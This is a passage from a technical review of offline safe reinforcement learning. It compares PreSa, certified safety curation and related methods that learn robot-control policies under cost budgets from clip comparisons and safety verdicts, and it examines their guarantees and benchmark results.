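$$u(\sigma)=\psi(\sigma,\pi)-z_{\text{ref}},\qquad \psi(\sigma,\pi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

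The σ inside the brackets is a clip, and z_ref is the average score of the clips. Suppose a safe clip has a score of 2, an unsafe one has −1 and the average is 0.5. Their scores relative to z_ref are then 1.5 and −1.5. Without z_ref, PreSa could fit the safe clips by raising all the scores together. Gong and colleagues found that PreSa had trouble finding safe policies without z_ref.

The safety loss has one term for safe clips and one for unsafe ones:

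$$\lambda_s\,\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\big[1-\operatorname{sigmoid}(u)\big]+\lambda_u\,\mathbb E_{\text{unsafe}}\big[1-\operatorname{sigmoid}(-u)\big] ,$$

where sigmoid is the function that TraC uses. It gives the probability with which the policy's scores assign the correct verdict to a clip. In the example, this is 0.82 for both clips. The weights λ_s and λ_u compensate for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe clips. On four tasks, removing them raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72 times the budget and cut the reward from 0.28 to 0.02.

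This loss gives very little weight to badly misclassified clips, unlike TraC's logarithmic loss. If an unsafe clip has a relative score of 5, the gradient with respect to that score has a magnitude of only 0.007 under PreSa, compared with 0.99 under TraC. This protects PreSa from occasional false labels, but it also makes a confident mistake about a truly unsafe clip hard to correct.

PreSa then turns the safety loss into a constraint. It maximises agreement with the reward comparisons, subject to

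$$\mathbb E\big[\Pr(\text{correct safety verdict}\mid\sigma,\pi)\big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

The required average δ is 0.90 in SafetyGymnasium and 0.95 in BulletSafetyGym. The example's average of 0.82 is below both thresholds, so a Lagrange multiplier increases the weight on safety. The multiplier therefore depends on how well the policy's scores separate the logged clips, whereas in a CMDP it depends on the policy's predicted cost.

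The reward comparisons use the same log-ratios, so the reward and safety terms can conflict. Suppose a fast, unsafe clip earned more reward than a slow, safe one. The reward term pushes the fast clip's score above the slow clip's, while the safety term pushes the fast clip's score below average and the slow clip's above it. No policy can satisfy both, so the balance between them depends on the multiplier. When Gong and colleagues removed such comparisons by dropping every pair in which the higher-reward clip was unsafe, the average reward on eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. A lack of data does not explain the drop in reward, since PreSa earned 0.42 with only 100 unfiltered pairs. Unsafe clips apparently contain useful information about how to do the task.

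Gong and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound, but it does not support their conclusion that a policy that meets the safety objective on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. It bounds how well the scores classify new clips from the same source as the log, but the deployed policy produces its own clips, which may look different. The bound also concerns average accuracy, and a policy can classify 95% of logged clips correctly and still exceed its budget.

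### Ranking first and checking with 200 verdicts

Haroon and Fleming's certified safety curation is closer to BC-Safe, since it selects trajectories and clones them. It ranks them by the average state value described earlier, which a network learns from comparisons of clips, and it needs labels for only 200 episodes. SafeMIL also clones trajectories according to a learned safety score, but it gives them graded weights instead of keeping or discarding each one.

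Averaging state values over a long trajectory lets errors in individual values cancel, and it works better than using the lowest value. When Haroon and Fleming scored each trajectory by its average state value, eight of nine tasks stayed within budget, compared with four when they used the lowest.

The remaining decision is how many of the highest-scoring trajectories to keep. Keeping more gives the clone more data but includes more unsafe episodes. Haroon and Fleming test this choice with the 200 verdicts, which are on trajectories drawn at random from the whole log. They require that at most a share α of the selected trajectories be unsafe, and accept a probability of at most δ of certifying a selection that misses this target. They use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1.

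Take a small log in which the first candidate selection contains 20 trajectories, 8 of which happen to have a verdict. The target allows 5 unsafe ones. The test asks how surprising the verdicts would be if the selection just missed the target, with 6 unsafe trajectories and 14 safe ones. The chance that all 8 labelled trajectories would then be safe is

$$\binom{14}{8}\Big/\binom{20}{8}=\frac{3{,}003}{125{,}970}\approx 0.024 .$$

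This is below 0.1, so 8 safe verdicts certify the selection. If one of the 8 is unsafe, the selection fails, because the chance of finding at most one unsafe verdict is 0.19. With 5 labelled trajectories, even 5 safe verdicts would not be enough, because their chance is 0.13.

If the first selection passes, the procedure tests a larger one. Suppose this contains 40 trajectories, including the first 20, and 16 of the 40 have a verdict. The target now allows 10 unsafe trajectories, so the test uses 11 as the hypothetical number. If 11 were unsafe, the chance of at most 2 unsafe verdicts would be 0.08 and the chance of at most 3 would be 0.26, so the selection passes with 2 but fails with 3. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed.

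The fixed order keeps repeated testing from increasing the risk of a false pass, as it usually would. To certify any selection that misses the target, the procedure must first pass the earliest such selection in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%, however many tests follow. The proof holds even if the learned values are poor, provided the ranking is fixed before the random draw, though poor values make the procedure fail more often.

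In the experiments, the first candidate is the top 15% of the log, which contains about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories. In a large log, certifying a limit of 25% requires that at most 4 of those 30, or about 13%, be unsafe. If the first candidate fails, the procedure issues no certificate but still selects part of the log and clones it. The size of this selection is a cautious estimate of the safe share of the log.

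### What the certificate covers

Under the guarantee, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a wrong certificate, but more than 10% of the certificates it issues can be wrong. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw of 200 on HalfCheetah, only 18% of draws produced a certificate, so up to 10/18, or 56%, of those certificates could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. On Ant, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

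The certificate also depends on correct verdicts. If annotators overlook one in five unsafe episodes, a selection with 25% labelled unsafe would actually contain about 31% unsafe episodes. Haroon and Fleming generated all the comparisons and verdicts from the simulator's cost function, not from human labels. In some tests they added errors to the comparisons, which made the ranking worse but produced no false certificates.

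Most importantly, the certificate describes the training data, not the policy. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, which was well within the target, although the test could not certify this. The policy cloned from them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. A larger selection, made with a less cautious estimate of the safe share, gave a cost of 14.6. The smaller selection may have contained too little data to learn from, but chance could also explain much of the gap, since there were only five training runs and the 95% interval around the higher cost was ±62.

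A selection can also fail the test and still produce a safe policy, because verdicts count an episode with a cost of 26 as fully unsafe when the budget is 25. The procedure issued certificates on only 4 of the 15 tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1), but its policies kept the average cost within budget on 12, including eight where the selection was uncertified.

These counts use the average cost. Haroon and Fleming ran the policies, pooled episodes from all the tasks, and estimated a 22% probability that a single episode exceeds its budget, compared with 63% for clones of the whole log and 24% for BC-Safe. None of these policies would suit someone who needs every episode to stay within budget.

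Some of the policies are also safe because they do little. On PointButton1, where a robot has to press buttons, the reward was −0.10, compared with 7.45 for plain cloning. On PointGoal1, it was 7.2, compared with 17.5. Three of the running robots lost much less reward, keeping 82% to 99% of what plain cloning earned.

Training the same network architecture only on the 200 verdicts kept 11 tasks within budget. Using the comparisons kept only one more task within budget, but it left the verdicts free for the test. Randomly choosing as many trajectories as there were truly safe ones kept only one task within budget, so some safety signal is essential.

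### Missing comparisons

Haroon and Fleming trained three methods on the exact step costs. CDT kept five of the fifteen tasks within budget, CPQ four and COptiDICE two. CDT lets the user set a lower cost target, but even with the safest target for each task, it kept only seven within budget. On the eight tasks where robots reach goals or press buttons, CDT exceeded the budget at every target Haroon and Fleming tried, down to a fifth of the budget.

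They describe CDT as the strongest method with full labels, but they did not test the stronger ones. They cite TraC and FISOR without running either, and their comparison also omits Brahmanage and Kumar's budget-tracking method, which met the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks. The comparison therefore shows that certified curation can beat some well-known methods that use step costs, but it does not show that step costs are of little use.

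Gong and colleagues tested on the same fifteen tasks, so their results help show how the missing methods compare. The next table shows the number of tasks with an average cost within budget. Gong and colleagues averaged over three budgets, the higher two being 40 and 80, whereas Haroon and Fleming used only 20 or 25.

| Method | Safety labels | Gong and colleagues, three budgets | Haroon and Fleming, one budget |
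|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | verdict on every trajectory | 13 | 12 |
| TraC | verdict on every trajectory | 13 | not tested |
| Certified curation | comparisons of clips, 200 verdicts | not tested | 12 |
| PreSa | verdicts on clips | 10 | not tested |
| Cloning of safe clips | verdicts on clips | 6 | 2 |
| CDT | every step | 6 | 5 |
| CPQ | every step | 5 | 4 |
| COptiDICE | every step | 4 | 2 |

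Every method in both columns did slightly worse in the stricter test. TraC would probably also lose a task or two, leaving it about level with certified curation. It would need far more verdicts but make better use of the rewards.

Haroon and Fleming also retrained CDT on certified selections from the four tasks with certificates, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. On CarGoal1, CDT's average cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8, though its reward fell from 26 to 7.5. With a looser limit of 40% unsafe trajectories, CDT was safe on only 14 of 24 selections, while simple clones were safe on 22. CDT targets high rewards, so it seems to pick out the unsafe trajectories that earn them, whereas a clone averages over the whole selection.

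### Conflicting results for safe clips

Haroon and Fleming cloned every safe clip and stayed within the cost limit on only two tasks. They conclude that cutting up trajectories destroys the behaviour that keeps them safe. However, PreSa also learns from labels on clips, and it stayed within the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in tests by Gong and colleagues.

In the driving log, a short clip can be labelled safe even though it contains a mistake. A budget of 1 for five steps allows 0.6 for a three-step clip. Steps 1 to 3 have no cost, so that clip is labelled safe, and a policy cloned from safe clips would learn to accelerate towards the slower car. BC-Safe would instead discard the whole drive. A clip has to be long enough to include both the mistake and its consequence. A four-step clip is allowed 0.8, and the one containing the acceleration has a cost of 1, so it is labelled unsafe.

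PreSa has the same limitation with short clips, but it also learns from the unsafe ones. If a clip shows tailgating, PreSa makes the actions in it less likely, whereas cloning can only leave the clip out. When Gong and colleagues gave both methods the same safety labels, PreSa kept 31 of the 38 tasks within the cost limit and cloning safe clips kept 21. PreSa also had reward comparisons, so the unsafe clips may not account for the whole difference. On two running robots, however, cloning safe clips was safer. Its cost was 0.54 times the limit on HalfCheetah and 0.64 times on Hopper, compared with 4.11 and 5.89 times for PreSa.

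The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. The result of two out of fifteen is evidence against cloning safe clips at a strict budget, but not against labelling clips, since certified curation also learns its ranking from clips. Haroon and Fleming's closest test of PreSa's approach was contrastive preference learning (CPL), which applies a similar log-ratio score directly to comparisons. Trained on the same safety comparisons as certified curation, CPL kept four tasks within budget. But it did not have the safe-or-unsafe verdicts that PreSa relies on, so its failure does not show how PreSa would perform at the stricter budget.

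### The price of keeping trajectories whole

Selecting whole trajectories gives up most of the stitching that makes offline learning attractive. Suppose a warehouse robot makes two deliveries per episode. A careful delivery costs 0 and a careless one 30, and the budget is 20. Every logged episode has one delivery of each kind, with the careful one first in half the episodes and second in the other half. Every episode therefore costs 30 and is labeled unsafe. BC-Safe has nothing to clone, TraC has no desirable trajectories, and certified curation cannot find a selection with a lower proportion of unsafe episodes. But if the robot starts both deliveries from a state that appears in all the episodes, a learner with step costs could combine the two careful deliveries into an episode that costs 0.

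Labeling clips instead of whole trajectories would solve the problem in this example. If each delivery is one clip, the careful deliveries are labeled safe and the careless ones unsafe, so a policy can learn to make both deliveries carefully. Short clips can thus allow stitching that whole-trajectory labels rule out, but they are more likely to separate a mistake from its consequence. The right clip length depends on how long mistakes take to show, which annotators may be able to estimate better than the learning algorithm can.

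A cloned policy can still stitch trajectories together to some extent, because where two selected trajectories pass through the same state, it may enter along one and leave along the other. But it can't use the good parts of the trajectories that the selection removed, and these parts can be most of the log. With a budget of 25 violations, for example, removing a 1,000-step episode with 26 violations also removes 974 steps without a violation.

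In their results, CDT was safe on five tasks, and on each it earned more reward than certified curation, from 2% more on Walker2d to 46% more on Hopper. Stitching may not explain the difference, since CDT also had the exact rewards and a larger network. Discarding data can also make a policy less safe. On Walker2d, where the cost budget was 20, CPL had an average cost of 17 when it trained on the full log and 51 when it trained on a certified selection about a fifth as large.

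Whole-trajectory methods benefit from logs in which the agent stays cautious throughout an episode, as the expert does in the corridor example. Many DSRL episodes are cautious from start to finish because cautious policies produced them. A log from human drivers who are usually careful but make one serious mistake per trip could contain very few safe episodes, even if nearly every step were good.

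Even a correct selection can fail when the safe episodes are poor examples to imitate. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, cloning all the truly safe trajectories still exceeded the budget, so better ranking alone is unlikely to help. Collecting more verdicts helps to certify a selection only if enough of it is safe. On PointGoal1, where the highest-scoring trajectories are mostly safe, increasing the sample from 200 to 360 would raise the chance of a certificate from 66% to 90%. On Hopper, more than 25% of even the top-ranked selection is unsafe, and labelling more of the same log would only confirm this. A certificate at the 25% level would require a better ranking or new, safer episodes.
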